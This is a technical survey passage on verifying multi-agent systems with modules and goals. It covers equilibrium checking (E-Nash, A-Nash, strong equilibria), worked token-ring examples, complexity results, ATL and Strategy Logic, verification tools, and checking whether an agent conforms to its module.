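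Given a game G and a formula φ, one adds two agents who freely control new variables p and q. Their goals are φ ∨ (p ↔ q) and φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). The other agents keep their goals and any modules they have. The new game has an equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium run of G satisfies φ.

If G has such an equilibrium, the new agents reach their goals because φ holds, and the others have the same reasons as before not to deviate. Conversely, φ must hold on any equilibrium run of the new game, since otherwise one of the new agents could reach its goal by changing its variable in round 0. Removing these two agents and having the remaining agents' machines compute p and q themselves gives an equilibrium of G. The proof has no gap about legality, because the reduction does not change the modules and so strategies that were legal before are still legal.

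Agents 3 and 4 in the counterexample are such a pair. The formula F y → (p ↔ q) is equivalent to G¬y ∨ (p ↔ q), so with these agents present, an equilibrium exists exactly when agents 1 and 2 have an equilibrium in which y stays false forever. Under the modules they have none, because agent 1 can always make agent 2 set y to true. Applying Theorem 2 and then the unrepaired construction from Theorem 1 gives the wrong result that such an equilibrium exists.

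The two reductions can share one pair of extra agents. The proof for H* preserves the run as well as the existence of an equilibrium, so it is enough to replace TH(A) with TH(A) ∧ φ in the extra agents' goals:

- (TH(A) ∧ φ) ∨ (r ↔ s)
- (TH(A) ∧ φ) ∨ ¬(r ↔ s)

With the repaired goals for the original agents, this iterated Boolean game has an equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium of the original game satisfies φ. The new game has n + 2 agents, whereas applying the reductions one after the other gives n + 4.

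A-Nash needs no separate construction, because φ holds on every equilibrium run exactly when ¬φ holds on none. One can therefore solve E-Nash for ¬φ and reverse the answer. For example, to check whether every equilibrium of the token ring satisfies GF¬x₀, one checks whether some equilibrium satisfies its negation, FG x₀, "from some point on, agent 0 is always using the resource". None does, so every equilibrium satisfies GF¬x₀.

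A positive answer to A-Nash can be vacuous. The original four-agent game in the counterexample has no equilibrium, so every formula, including F y and its negation, holds on all of its equilibrium runs. To rule this out, an analyst has to check separately that an equilibrium exists, which means solving E-Nash for the formula ⊤.

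## Checking what rational agents will do under their modules

Besides E-Nash and A-Nash, Gutierrez and colleagues study whether a given legal profile in a game with modules and goals is a Nash equilibrium (membership), and whether the game has any equilibrium (existence, or "non-emptiness").

Every equilibrium run is legal, so a property that holds on all legal runs also holds on all equilibrium runs. If a property fails on some legal run, the equilibrium questions become useful for finding out whether agents with these goals would ever produce such a run.

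### The token ring under two goals

In the token ring, xᵢ means that agent i is using the shared resource and yᵢ means that it is passing on the token. The run starts at {y₂}, and in every round only one agent has a choice.

| Current valuation | Possible next valuations | Agent that chooses |
|---|---|---|
| {y₂} or {x₀} | {x₀}, {y₀} | 0 |
| {y₀} or {x₁} | {x₁}, {y₁} | 1 |
| {y₁} or {x₂} | {x₂}, {y₂} | 2 |

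The modules alone guarantee mutual exclusion, since exactly one variable is true in each of the six reachable valuations. They do not determine whether an agent starves, meaning that after some point it never has the token again. There are two kinds of legal run. In a circulating run, every stay in the resource ends, so the token keeps going round and each agent has it infinitely often. In a stuck run, some agent enters the resource and never leaves.

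Gutierrez and colleagues first give each agent the goal GF(xᵢ ∨ yᵢ), which means having the token infinitely often. Every circulating run that finite machines can generate is then an equilibrium run, because all three agents reach their goals. But there is also an equilibrium in which every agent plans to enter at its first opportunity and stay forever, which produces the run {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, …. Agent 0 reaches its goal. Agents 1 and 2 miss theirs and cannot change the outcome, because neither ever gets a choice. Freedom from starvation therefore fails the A-Nash test.

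The only stuck run that an equilibrium can produce is the one in which agent 0 keeps the token the first time it receives it. Agent 0 is always the first to receive the token. If the token gets stuck with agent 1 or 2, agent 0 misses its goal, although it could have entered in round 1 and stayed. If agent 0 passes the token on and keeps it only on a later visit, agent 1 misses its goal, although it could have kept the token when it had it.

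If each agent's goal is GF¬xᵢ, "be outside the resource infinitely often", no stuck run is an equilibrium. Each agent can guarantee its goal by leaving after one round or by never entering, because no other agent controls xᵢ. An agent that missed its goal would switch to such a strategy, so all agents reach their goals in every equilibrium. The equilibrium runs are exactly the circulating ones, and freedom from starvation passes A-Nash. The result is not vacuous, because there is an equilibrium in which all three agents pass the token on immediately.

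The two games thus differ in only one equilibrium run, {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, …, and that run changes the A-Nash answer. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a slightly different ring, in which each agent wants to be without the token infinitely often.

"Freedom from starvation" here means only that every agent keeps getting chances to use the resource. If all agents always pass the token on immediately, nobody ever uses it. The stronger property GF x₀, "agent 0 uses the resource infinitely often", therefore fails A-Nash under both goals.

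### How an algorithm finds the equilibrium runs

An algorithm cannot try all profiles, because there are infinitely many. In the 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues start instead with the agents that reach their goals. An agent j that misses its goal γⱼ stays with its strategy only if the other agents' strategies, σ₋ⱼ, make γⱼ false whatever j does. Gutierrez and colleagues call such a σ₋ⱼ a punishment profile against j. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when, for some set W of agents, every agent in W reaches its goal and, for each agent j outside W, σ₋ⱼ is a punishment profile against j.

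The algorithm follows this description:

1. Choose a set W of winners.
2. For each winner i, build an automaton that accepts the legal runs on which γᵢ is true.
3. For each loser j, build an automaton that accepts the runs that can occur under some legal punishment profile against j.
4. Intersect all these automata.
5. Do this for every possible W and take the union.

Step 3 takes the most computation and needs an automaton that reads trees. When the other agents fix their strategies, the ways j might play form a tree, with one branch for each resulting run. The tree automaton accepts a tree if j fails on every branch. A second automaton then accepts a run if it is a branch of some accepted tree.

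For the ring with the goal GF(xᵢ ∨ yᵢ), the algorithm has eight sets of winners to consider.

| Winners | Equilibrium runs |
|---|---|
| All three agents | The circulating runs |
| Agent 0 only | {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, … |
| Agents 0 and 1, or 0 and 2 | None, because if two agents have the token infinitely often, so does the third |
| Any set without agent 0, including the empty set | None, because the others cannot punish agent 0 |

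With the goal GF¬xᵢ nobody can punish anybody, so only the first row remains.

Step 3 has to treat legality differently for the punishers and the loser. On every branch of the tree, the condition is

TH(m₋ⱼ) ∧ (TH(mⱼ) → ¬γⱼ).

The punishers must obey their modules whatever happens, but they need to make γⱼ false only on branches where j obeys its own. If the condition were "the run is illegal or γⱼ is false", the punishers could succeed by violating their own modules, the same mistake as in the reduction to games without modules. Gutierrez and colleagues require in words that punishment strategies follow the modules, and the formula makes this explicit.

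An accepted run also yields the strategies behind it. Each agent runs one machine for the agreed run and one for each possible punishment, all in parallel. The agents follow the first machine as long as they all keep to the agreed run. If agent j departs from it, the others can identify j because each variable has only one owner, and they switch to the punishment for j.

To answer E-Nash, an analyst intersects the final automaton with an automaton for φ and checks whether any run remains. To answer A-Nash, the analyst intersects it with an automaton for ¬φ and checks that no run remains. The analyst can therefore build the automaton for the equilibrium runs once and use it to test many properties.

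### Checking a profile that someone supplies

Membership is easier to check because the strategies are given. For each agent that misses its goal, it is enough to check whether the agent could reach it with a different strategy while the other agents keep their strategies. Both published procedures need a correction about legality.

In the 2017 article, Gutierrez and colleagues test whether any run satisfies γᵢ and agrees with the machines of all the other agents. As printed, the test leaves out agent i's own module. For example, suppose a game has one agent, whose module is toggle and whose goal is G x. G x is satisfiable, so by this test the agent can improve its position. But the agent must reverse x in every round, so it can never reach its goal, and each of its legal strategies is an equilibrium. Adding the repaired formula TH(mᵢ) to the test corrects the error and does not change the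 complexity class.

The procedure in Gutierrez and colleagues' 2020 paper does take the modules into account, but it tests only whether the profile's run is legal. As in the two-agent arena, an illegal response by another agent can therefore hide a profitable deviation. The procedure is sound if an implementation first checks each machine against its own module, because the other agents' machines then never break a rule and the search for a legal run restricts only the agent that deviates.

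### What the four questions cost

The table gives the worst-case results for agents that observe all variables.

| Goals | Membership | Existence | E-Nash and A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard | 2EXPTIME-hard |
| LDLf | PSPACE-complete | in 2EXPTIME | in 2EXPTIME |

The LTL and CTL rows come from the 2017 article by Gutierrez and colleagues. "Hard" means at least as hard as every problem in the class, so for CTL the last two columns give lower bounds without matching upper bounds. The article's summary table lists CTL membership under 2EXPTIME, but the proposition it refers to proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

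Finding an equilibrium is much harder than checking one because it includes synthesis, the problem of constructing a strategy that guarantees a formula φ against every opponent. Suppose agent 1 has the goal φ, agent 2 has the goal ¬φ, and two further agents play matching pennies unless φ is true, so that φ holds in every equilibrium. In any equilibrium, agent 2 loses and can't win by changing its strategy, so agent 1 can force φ. Conversely, a strategy that forces φ gives an equilibrium. Synthesis from LTL formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm that decides whether an equilibrium exists needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

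Gutierrez and colleagues use this construction to prove the lower bound in the 2020 paper. Agent 2's goal in the proof has to be "no prefix of the run satisfies φ", which requires the quantifier ∀ over prefixes. They state 2EXPTIME-completeness for LDLf goals in general, but their proof establishes it only for the language with quantifiers, so only the upper bound in the table follows for plain LDLf goals.

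For LTL goals, the existence, E-Nash and A-Nash problems are 2EXPTIME-complete with or without modules. The problems are this hard even with only two agents, but Gao and colleagues note that they are in PSPACE with a single agent.

Limited observation makes a much larger difference. For agents with LTL goals that see only some of the variables, Gao and colleagues report that the existence question is in 2EXPTIME for two agents and undecidable for more than two, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every game. Synthesis with limited observation is decidable, so the difficulty lies in the equilibrium question. In 2020 Gutierrez and colleagues left open whether the same holds for LDLf goals.

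Considering only memoryless strategies reduces the complexity. An algorithm can then guess a complete profile and check it, which puts the existence question for LDLf goals in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Gutierrez and colleagues claim that PSPACE suffices if the number of guards is polynomial in the number of variables, but they wrongly infer that there are then only polynomially many states. Ten agents that each control one variable freely need 40 commands in total, but the game has 1,024 valuations, and a memoryless strategy may respond differently to each of them.

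### Tools

The first implementation was EAGLE, which handles SRML modules with CTL goals. Gutierrez and colleagues describe it as a prototype of limited scope.

In 2017 Gao and colleagues used the model checker MCMAS to decide whether games with two agents and no modules have an equilibrium. With two agents the search for winners and punishments comes down to three cases:

- One run satisfies both goals.
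- Each agent has a strategy that prevents the other from reaching its goal.
- One agent has a strategy under which the other always fails, while its own goal is true on at least one of the remaining runs.

An equilibrium exists if any of these conditions holds. Gao and colleagues wrote the conditions in Strategy Logic and used several kinds of goal: formulas with G as the only temporal operator, formulas with only F, combinations of the two, and unrestricted LTL. MCMAS generally finished in under ten minutes for systems with a few dozen states. Running times for the first three kinds of goal differed by seconds, while those for unrestricted LTL grew faster. When X was the only temporal operator, MCMAS could handle up to about 10,000 states in the same time.

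In a game without modules, k variables give 2^k states, so a few dozen states correspond to only five or six variables. Agents in the experiments are assumed not to remember earlier rounds, so the program can miss an equilibrium that requires memory. Gao and colleagues consider the performance acceptable for systems with up to a hundred states but inadequate for industrial systems.

Two agents without modules were chosen as the easiest case, to find out how fast rational verification can be at best. Applying the same method to modules requires first moving their rules into the agents' goals, which enlarges the system. For example, the token ring has six variables but can reach only six valuations. The reduced game has five agents, and because it drops the modules and adds two variables, it has 256 valuations.

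EVE, the tool presented in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), works directly on the arena's transition system. It takes as input SRML modules, an LTL goal for each agent and, for E-Nash or A-Nash, an LTL property. It can also construct the strategies of an equilibrium.

EVE first translates each goal into a deterministic automaton with a parity condition. Such an automaton assigns a number to each of its states and accepts a run according to whether the largest number that recurs forever is even or odd. Combining these automata with the arena gives a game in which an agent's success depends only on the numbers that recur. For each set of winners, EVE then does the following:

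1. For each loser, it solves a two-player parity game between that agent and all the others, to find the states in which the others can punish it.
2. It removes every step from which a loser could escape punishment by deviating.
3. It searches the remaining graph for a run on which all the winners succeed.

This method replaces the tree automata with parity games, which existing specialised software can solve. The benchmarks include the replica managers described earlier. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* reports that EVE performed well compared with other tools for the same problems. The worst case remains doubly exponential, because translating the goals can produce very large automata. The number of possible sets of winners also doubles with each additional agent.

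### Would the agents play an equilibrium?

A-Nash is vacuous when a game has no equilibrium, but Gutierrez and colleagues treat this absence as a finding in its own right. They call such a system inherently unstable, since whatever strategies the agents adopt, at least one would rather have chosen differently. A designer can respond by changing the game, for instance with taxes that make some choices less attractive.

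If a game has several equilibria, the agents also have to settle on the same one. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that agents might choose an equilibrium that stands out, such as one in which everybody reaches their goal. They add that a designer need not worry about the choice if every equilibrium has the desired property.

This second reply assumes that the agents coordinate. Suppose agent 1 controls x, agent 2 controls y, both choose freely, and both have the goal G(x ↔ y). Every equilibrium satisfies this formula, because otherwise either agent could achieve its goal by matching the other's predictable choices. The formula therefore passes A-Nash. But it can still fail if the agents follow different equilibria. If agent 1 always makes x true, expecting agent 2 to do the same with y, while agent 2 follows an equilibrium in which y is always false, the formula fails in round 0.

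The suggestion about equilibria that stand out also does not help in the ring when the goal is to have the token infinitely often. All agents achieve this goal on runs where the token circulates. But agent 0 can guarantee its goal by entering the resource and staying, whereas if it passes the token on, it depends on the others to return it. The equilibrium that starves agents 1 and 2 is therefore safer for agent 0.

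Coordination matters less when each agent can guarantee its own goal, as with GF¬xᵢ, because the agents then do not need to predict one another or know one another's goals. The equilibrium runs are the legal runs on which all goals are true, so A-Nash reduces to checking whether TH(A) and the goals together imply φ. We can test whether a game is of this kind by solving the realizability problem for each agent. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that this problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals. It is EXPTIME-complete for "objective" LTL formulas, in which no temporal operator occurs inside ¬, ∧ or another ordinary connective.

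In other games, the analysis assumes that agents know the rules and one another's goals, and Gutierrez and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work. The analyst must also specify the agents' goals correctly, because the results can depend heavily on them, as they do in the ring. If the goals are uncertain, the analyst can repeat the analysis for each plausible set of goals or use a check that doesn't assume the agents are rational.

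### Deviations by groups

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. In an example from the 2020 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues, agent 1 controls p and wants q to be true in round 0, while agent 2 controls q and wants p to be true. Neither can affect its own goal, so every profile is an equilibrium, including those in which both fail but could both succeed by changing their strategies together.

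The 2017 article contains a less artificial case, based on the deferred acceptance algorithm for matching two groups, such as doctors and hospitals. Agents m₁ and m₂ make proposals, which f₁ and f₂ accept or decline. Every agent wants to be permanently matched with someone it approves of. Both proposers approve only of f₁, and both recipients approve only of m₁. Gutierrez and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which m₁ proposes to f₂, who accepts, and m₂ proposes to f₁, who accepts offers from m₂ only. Both m₁ and f₁ would prefer to be matched with each other, but neither can achieve this by changing only its own strategy, because m₁ never proposes to f₁ and f₁ would decline if m₁ did.

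They fix this by changing the proposers' goals, so that each aims to propose to everyone it approves of before approaching anyone else. Agent m₁ can achieve this alone, and f₁ can then accept. With these goals, no equilibrium leaves such a pair apart.

The alternative is to use a stronger equilibrium concept. A profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of agents can change strategies together so that every member gains. When goals are either met or missed, only agents that miss their goals can belong to such a group. Strong equilibrium excludes the bad outcomes in both examples.

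It does not solve every such problem. Under the goal of having the token infinitely often, the starving equilibrium of the ring is strong, because agents 1 and 2 cannot take the token from agent 0 even if they cooperate.

A more realistic goal for the ring, GF xᵢ ∧ GF¬xᵢ, would be to both use and leave the resource infinitely often. If all agents plan to enter and never leave, agent 0 holds the resource forever and every agent fails. This is a Nash equilibrium, since agent 1 would occupy the resource forever if agent 0 left. It is not strong, because all three could agree to take turns. In another profile, agents 1 and 2 take turns while agent 0 always passes the token on, because agent 1 threatens to occupy the resource forever if agent 0 enters. Only agent 0 fails to reach its goal, and it cannot change that alone, so this equilibrium is strong. However, agent 1 would fail to reach its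 own goal if it carried out the threat.

To find strong equilibria, Gutierrez and colleagues extend their algorithm from punishing individual losers to punishing every group of losers. They state that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is still in 2EXPTIME. However, their automaton looks for a separate punishment for each group, and these punishments may be incompatible. The following game, which is not in the paper, shows the problem when all agents set their variables freely.

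| Agent | Controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x ∧ X(¬z ∨ y) |
| 2 | y | x ∧ X(z ∧ y) |
| 3 | z | ⊤ |
| 4 | p | x → (p ↔ q) |
| 5 | q | x → ¬(p ↔ q) |

The game has no strong equilibrium. If x is true in round 0, agents 4 and 5 play matching pennies, and the loser can gain by changing strategy alone. If x is false in round 0, agents 1 and 2 both fail. Suppose agent 1 makes x true instead. If agent 3 responds with z false in round 1, agent 1 succeeds alone. If agent 3 responds with z true, agents 1 and 2 both succeed as long as agent 2 makes y true.

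The automaton nevertheless accepts the run on which all variables are always false. To punish agent 1 alone, agent 3 makes z true and agent 2 keeps y false. To punish agents 1 and 2 together, agent 3 makes z false. To punish agent 2 alone, agent 1 keeps x false. Each punishment works separately, but the first two require opposite values of z. When agent 3 sees x become true, it cannot yet tell whether agent 2 is also deviating, so it does not know which value to choose.

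The difficulty does not arise for ordinary Nash equilibrium, where only one agent deviates and can be identified by its variables. For strong equilibrium, a correct algorithm has to test all groups of agents against the same strategy profile, and the stated 2EXPTIME bound needs a proof based on such an algorithm.

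## Checking modules without assuming rational agents

Equilibrium checks depend on the agents' goals and on how sensibly the agents pursue them. An analyst may know neither, for example because other people wrote the agents. The modules still make it possible to ask three questions:

- Does every legal run satisfy a requirement φ?
- Can a group of agents force φ with legal strategies, whatever the others legally do?
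- Does a particular agent, given as a finite-state machine, conform to its module?

### Requirements on every legal run

A requirement φ holds on every legal run of an arena A exactly when TH(A) → φ is valid, meaning true on every sequence of valuations. In the two-agent arena, the repaired module formulas are TH(m₁) = G(¬(x ∧ y) → (Xx ↔ y)) and TH(m₂) = y ∧ G((x ↔ ¬y) → (Xy ↔ y)). Let φ be (x ∧ y) ∨ X(x ∧ y), "both variables are true together in round 0 or round 1". The proof is short:

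1. TH(m₂) makes y true in round 0.
2. If x is also true in round 0, φ holds.
3. If x is false in round 0, TH(m₁) gives x the old value of y, which is true, and TH(m₂) leaves y unchanged. Both variables are then true in round 1.

Proving φ requires both modules. The run on which both variables are always false satisfies TH(m₁) but not φ, and the run {y}, {y}, {y}, … satisfies TH(m₂) but not φ. By contrast, G(¬y → X¬x) follows from TH(m₁) alone, because agent 1 must copy y whenever y is false. This requirement therefore holds even if agent 2 breaks its module.

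The requirement GF(x ∧ y) is not valid for this arena, because even GF y fails if agent 2 leaves y false forever at ∅.

In principle, this check needs only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can generate valuations from the modules one at a time and discard each after use. Practical tools usually store the states they have visited to avoid repeating the same work many times, and these soon fill the memory. For example, if 20 agents each control one variable freely, their 80 commands expand into about a million valuations and over a trillion steps.

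Many tools therefore represent sets of valuations symbolically, with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph that tests one variable after another and stores identical parts only once. The set of all valuations of 20 variables needs only a single node. Less regular sets can need exponentially many nodes.

### What a group can force

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ to temporal logic, where C is a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in C have strategies that together make φ true whatever the other agents do, even if those agents are irrational and act against their own goals.

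*Module Checking of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga and Murano, 2015) uses perfect-recall strategies, which pick an available action after every history. In an arena, the available actions are the enabled commands, so these strategies are legal even off the path of play. In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. The extension ATL* allows any LTL formula there, with further ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ operators allowed inside it.

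The following formulas concern the two-agent arena. The choice of an initial command counts as part of a strategy.

| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ GF y | yes | Agent 2 can always keep y true |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ GF ¬x | yes | Agent 1 can make x false every time both variables are true |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ GF x | no | Agent 2 can make y false, after which x becomes false and stays false until agent 2 changes y |
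| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G(x ∧ y) | yes | Both agents start with their variables true and keep them so; neither can ensure this alone |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F y | yes | After any legal history, agent 2 can still make y true |

The empty group has no choices to make, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every legal run. The last formula therefore describes an ability that agent 2 never loses. It is true even though GF y fails on some legal runs, because agent 2 need not use this ability.

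If a group cannot force φ, the other agents may also be unable to force ¬φ. In matching pennies, agent 1 cannot force p ↔ q and agent 2 cannot force the opposite, because each would have to know the other's simultaneous choice.

### Strategy Logic

ATL says nothing about which strategies the agents use, only that suitable ones exist. Strategy Logic has variables for strategies. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, describe its two additions to LTL: the quantifiers ⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ("there is a strategy s") and s ("for every strategy s"), and the binding (a, s), which makes agent a follow strategy s. For example, the formula

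⟨⟨s⟩⟩ t (1, s)(2, s)(3, t) G¬fail

means that agents 1 and 2 have one common strategy that avoids failure whatever agent 3 does. ATL* cannot express that two agents follow the same strategy. In an arena, a shared strategy must also be legal for each agent that follows it.

Strategy Logic can also express Nash equilibrium. For two agents with goals γ₁ and γ₂, an equilibrium exists when the following formula is true:

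⟨⟨s⟩⟩⟨⟨t⟩⟩ ( (⟨⟨u⟩⟩(1, u)(2, t)γ₁ → (1, s)(2, t)γ₁) ∧ (⟨⟨u⟩⟩(1, s)(2, u)γ₂ → (1, s)(2, t)γ₂) )

Each half means that if an agent could reach its goal by switching to some strategy u, it already reaches that goal with its current strategy.

This expressive power makes model checking for full Strategy Logic non-elementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. The height of the tower grows with the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Mogavero and colleagues therefore study the one-goal fragment, in which a block of quantifiers is followed by a single binding of all agents and a single temporal goal. Model checking for this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, as for ATL*. The equilibrium formula lies outside the fragment because it compares the same strategies s and t under several bindings.

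### The cost of ability checks on modules

Van der Hoek and colleagues found that ability checks on SRML modules are EXPTIME-complete for full ATL but PSPACE-complete for Coalition Logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X. A Coalition Logic formula of length n concerns at most n rounds, so an algorithm can explore one sequence of choices at a time and reuse its memory. In full ATL, a formula can require forcing an event "eventually", which may take exponentially many rounds.

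ATL model checking takes polynomial time when the input lists every state and the number of agents is fixed. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) shows that when the number of agents can vary, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ or Δ₃ᴾ, depending on the type of model. Both classes contain NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

These results assume that agents observe everything. ATL* model checking is undecidable if agents observe only part of the system and remember the whole history. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) considers agents with limited observation and no memory. Its systems are succinct, meaning that Boolean formulas describe the initial states, permitted actions and transitions.

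| Logic | Input lists every state | Succinct input |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy Logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| Coalition Logic, objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |

NEXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve by guessing an answer of exponential length and checking it in exponential time. P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time with polynomially many alternations between "there is" and "for every".

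A memoryless strategy is a table with one entry for each possible observation. With n observable variables it has up to 2^n entries, so writing it down can take exponential space, which is why the guess is in NEXP. The repeated questions are necessary because an ATL formula can contain one ability inside another, or deny that a group has an ability. Huang, Chen and Su had earlier claimed that ATL and ATL* are NEXP-complete in this setting, but He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. The upper-bound argument gives only AEXP(poly), and the lower-bound argument uses a formula from the one-step fragment, where the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

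The last two rows of the table differ in what "the group can force φ" means when agents are unsure of the current state. The objective reading requires the strategy to succeed from the actual state, while the subjective reading requires it to succeed from every state that some member of the group considers possible. For a one-step goal, the objective reading needs only one action per agent. On the subjective reading, a member may see different things in the many possible states, so the analyst again has to find a large table of actions.

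SRML arenas with visible variables fit this format if one treats each command as an action, its guard as the condition for allowing that action, and its assignments as the transition. The upper bounds in the table therefore apply to them. For the new lower bounds, He and colleagues give proofs for systems with arbitrary transition formulas but no separate proof for guarded commands.

### ATL*AS

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present the first tool written specifically for ATL*. It reads a subset of the MCMAS input language and handles both infinite runs and runs that end. To find the states in which a group C can force ψ on runs that end, it proceeds as follows:

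1. It translates ψ into a finite automaton.
2. It combines the system with the automaton, so that each combined state records both the state of the system and the progress towards ψ.
3. It marks a combined state as unsafe if the run has ended there and ψ is not true.
4. It repeatedly removes states in which C has no joint action that is certain to keep the system among the remaining safe states.

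C can force ψ from the remaining states. For infinite runs, the tool uses a parity game in which C commits to an action before the other agents respond.

In a counter benchmark with finite runs, a version that stored states individually took more than 27 hours to check nearly 500,000 states. The version that used binary decision diagrams (BDDs) checked more than three million in under an hour and a half. Formula length was more limiting than the number of states. With about 1,000 states, running times grew exponentially once a nested formula contained 12 or more events, and with 19 events every program for translating formulas into automata ran out of resources.

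Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also compared the infinite-run version with MCMAS-SL[1G], a tool for one-goal Strategy Logic. The benchmark is a scheduler for processes that share a resource, and the tools check whether each process can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] | ATL*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 21 | 4.0 s | 1.6 s |
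| 4 | 49 | about 4 minutes | 3.2 s |
| 5 | 113 | about 72 minutes | 6.9 s |
| 6 | 257 | about 17 hours | 21.4 s |

With six processes, ATL*AS was about 2,800 times faster. But the system had only 257 states, so the comparison mainly measures how well the tools translate formulas and solve games. It gives little information about large systems.

A further experiment modelled five servers, one attacker and two defenders with a shared budget. The defenders see only part of what happens, which ATL* does not allow for. The model therefore gives each defender a suspicion level for each server, which determines the available actions. In module terms, the suspicion level restricts the enabled commands instead of the strategy's observations. The tool found the smallest budget with which the defenders could ensure that a server was not compromised at the end of ten steps. This was 10, 12 or 14 units,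 depending on the rule for computing suspicion.

These budgets may be too low for real defenders who lack hidden information. The restriction prevents certain reactions to hidden events, but a strategy can still use hidden information to choose among the available actions.

### Strategies proposed by a language model

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to search for strategies and a model checker to test them. Their logic, NatATL, considers only strategies that are short enough for a person to follow. Such a strategy is an ordered list of guarded actions, and the agent performs the first action whose guard is true. The last guard is always ⊤, so the list always gives the agent exactly one action. The commands in an SRML module are unordered, and the agent may choose any that is enabled.

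A bound k limits the total size of the guards. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with k, and existing tools test them one by one. Aruta and colleagues instead prompted Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, to generate a strategy from the game and the goal. The model checker VITAMIN then tested whether the strategy respected the bound, used only available actions and achieved the goal whatever the other agents did. After a failure, the language model could receive an explanation and generate another strategy.

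Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 games and report an accuracy of 92% on 1,411 of them. They counted 41 false positives, where the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected, and 72 false negatives, where it proposed none although an ordinary ATL check indicated that one might exist. Some of those 72 games may have no strategy that is short enough, because the ATL check does not apply the bound k. They left out another 51 cases whose output was cut off or unreadable.

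The method never accepts a wrong strategy, because VITAMIN checks each one. If it finds no strategy, one may still exist unless the ATL check rules it out. Exhaustive search gives a definite answer either way, but the exhaustive tool NatSTV timed out on a game with 14 states, three agents and k = 10. The new method took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, 11 agents and k = 100. On very small games it took about 70 seconds, while NatSTV took less than one.

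### Does an agent conform to its module?

An ability check produces a strategy that an agent could use, but the agent may run a different program, which has to be checked separately. Let σᵢ be the agent's machine and mᵢ its module. This second check combines σᵢ with the automaton that accepts the runs mᵢ allows. Since the automaton stores only the last valuation, a combined state is a pair (q, v), where q is an internal state of the machine and v is a valuation.

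1. Check that the machine's first output comes from an initial command, and begin with the pairs that are possible in round 0.
2. For each pair (q, v), compute the machine's next internal state and output.
3. If no enabled command gives this output from v, stop and report the path that led here.
4. Otherwise, add a new pair for every combination of values that the other agents may choose, and continue until no new pairs appear.

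In the token ring, agent 1's module lets it enter the resource or pass the token on only when y₀ ∨ x₁ is true. Suppose a programmer has tested agent 1 only with partners that always pass the token on immediately, so that it receives the token every four rounds. The programmer therefore writes a machine that goes through the internal states t₀, t₁, t₂ and t₃ in a four-round cycle, regardless of what it reads. The machine outputs nothing in t₀ and t₁, sets x₁ to true in t₂, and sets y₁ to true in t₃.

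| Pair | Agent 1's module allows next | The machine does next | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t₀, {y₂}) | nothing true | nothing true | yes |
| (t₁, {y₀}) | x₁ or y₁ true | x₁ true | yes |
| (t₂, {x₁}) | x₁ or y₁ true | y₁ true | yes |
| (t₃, {y₁}) | nothing true | nothing true | yes |
| (t₁, {x₀}) | nothing true | x₁ true | no |

The first four pairs occur in play with the test partners. The run repeats {y₂}, {y₀}, {x₁}, {y₁} forever, so no test with these partners would show a fault. The last pair occurs when agent 0 uses the resource in round 1 instead of passing the token on, which its module permits. If agent 0 then stays, the run begins {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀, x₁}, and two agents use the resource at once.

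A correct machine needs only three internal states. It waits until it reads that y₀ is true, uses the resource for one round, passes the token on and waits again. Its behaviour depends only on its internal state and y₀, so there are six cases to check, all legal.

The check's result depends on what the other agents may do in step 4. If they follow particular machines, the check covers only one run. If they follow their modules, it covers all legal play. If they may set their variables freely, it shows that the machine is a legal strategy in the full sense.

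When every agent conforms to its module, the system produces only legal runs, so the actual machines satisfy every requirement implied by TH(A). However, they may lack abilities that the modules allow. For example, the ring's modules make ⟨⟨0⟩⟩ F x₀ true because agent 0 can use the resource in round 1, but an agent 0 that always passes the token on also conforms to its module and never uses the resource.

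Jamroga and Murano describe the same problem for a coffee machine whose customers choose between black and white coffee. The model has a run on which the machine serves black coffee, but if no customer ever orders it, the machine never serves it. They therefore require a property to hold however the customers might limit their own choices. Checking this is called module checking, where a "module" is a system that interacts with an environment. It lets an analyst ask, for example, whether the part that pours coffee can serve customers on its own if they never order white.

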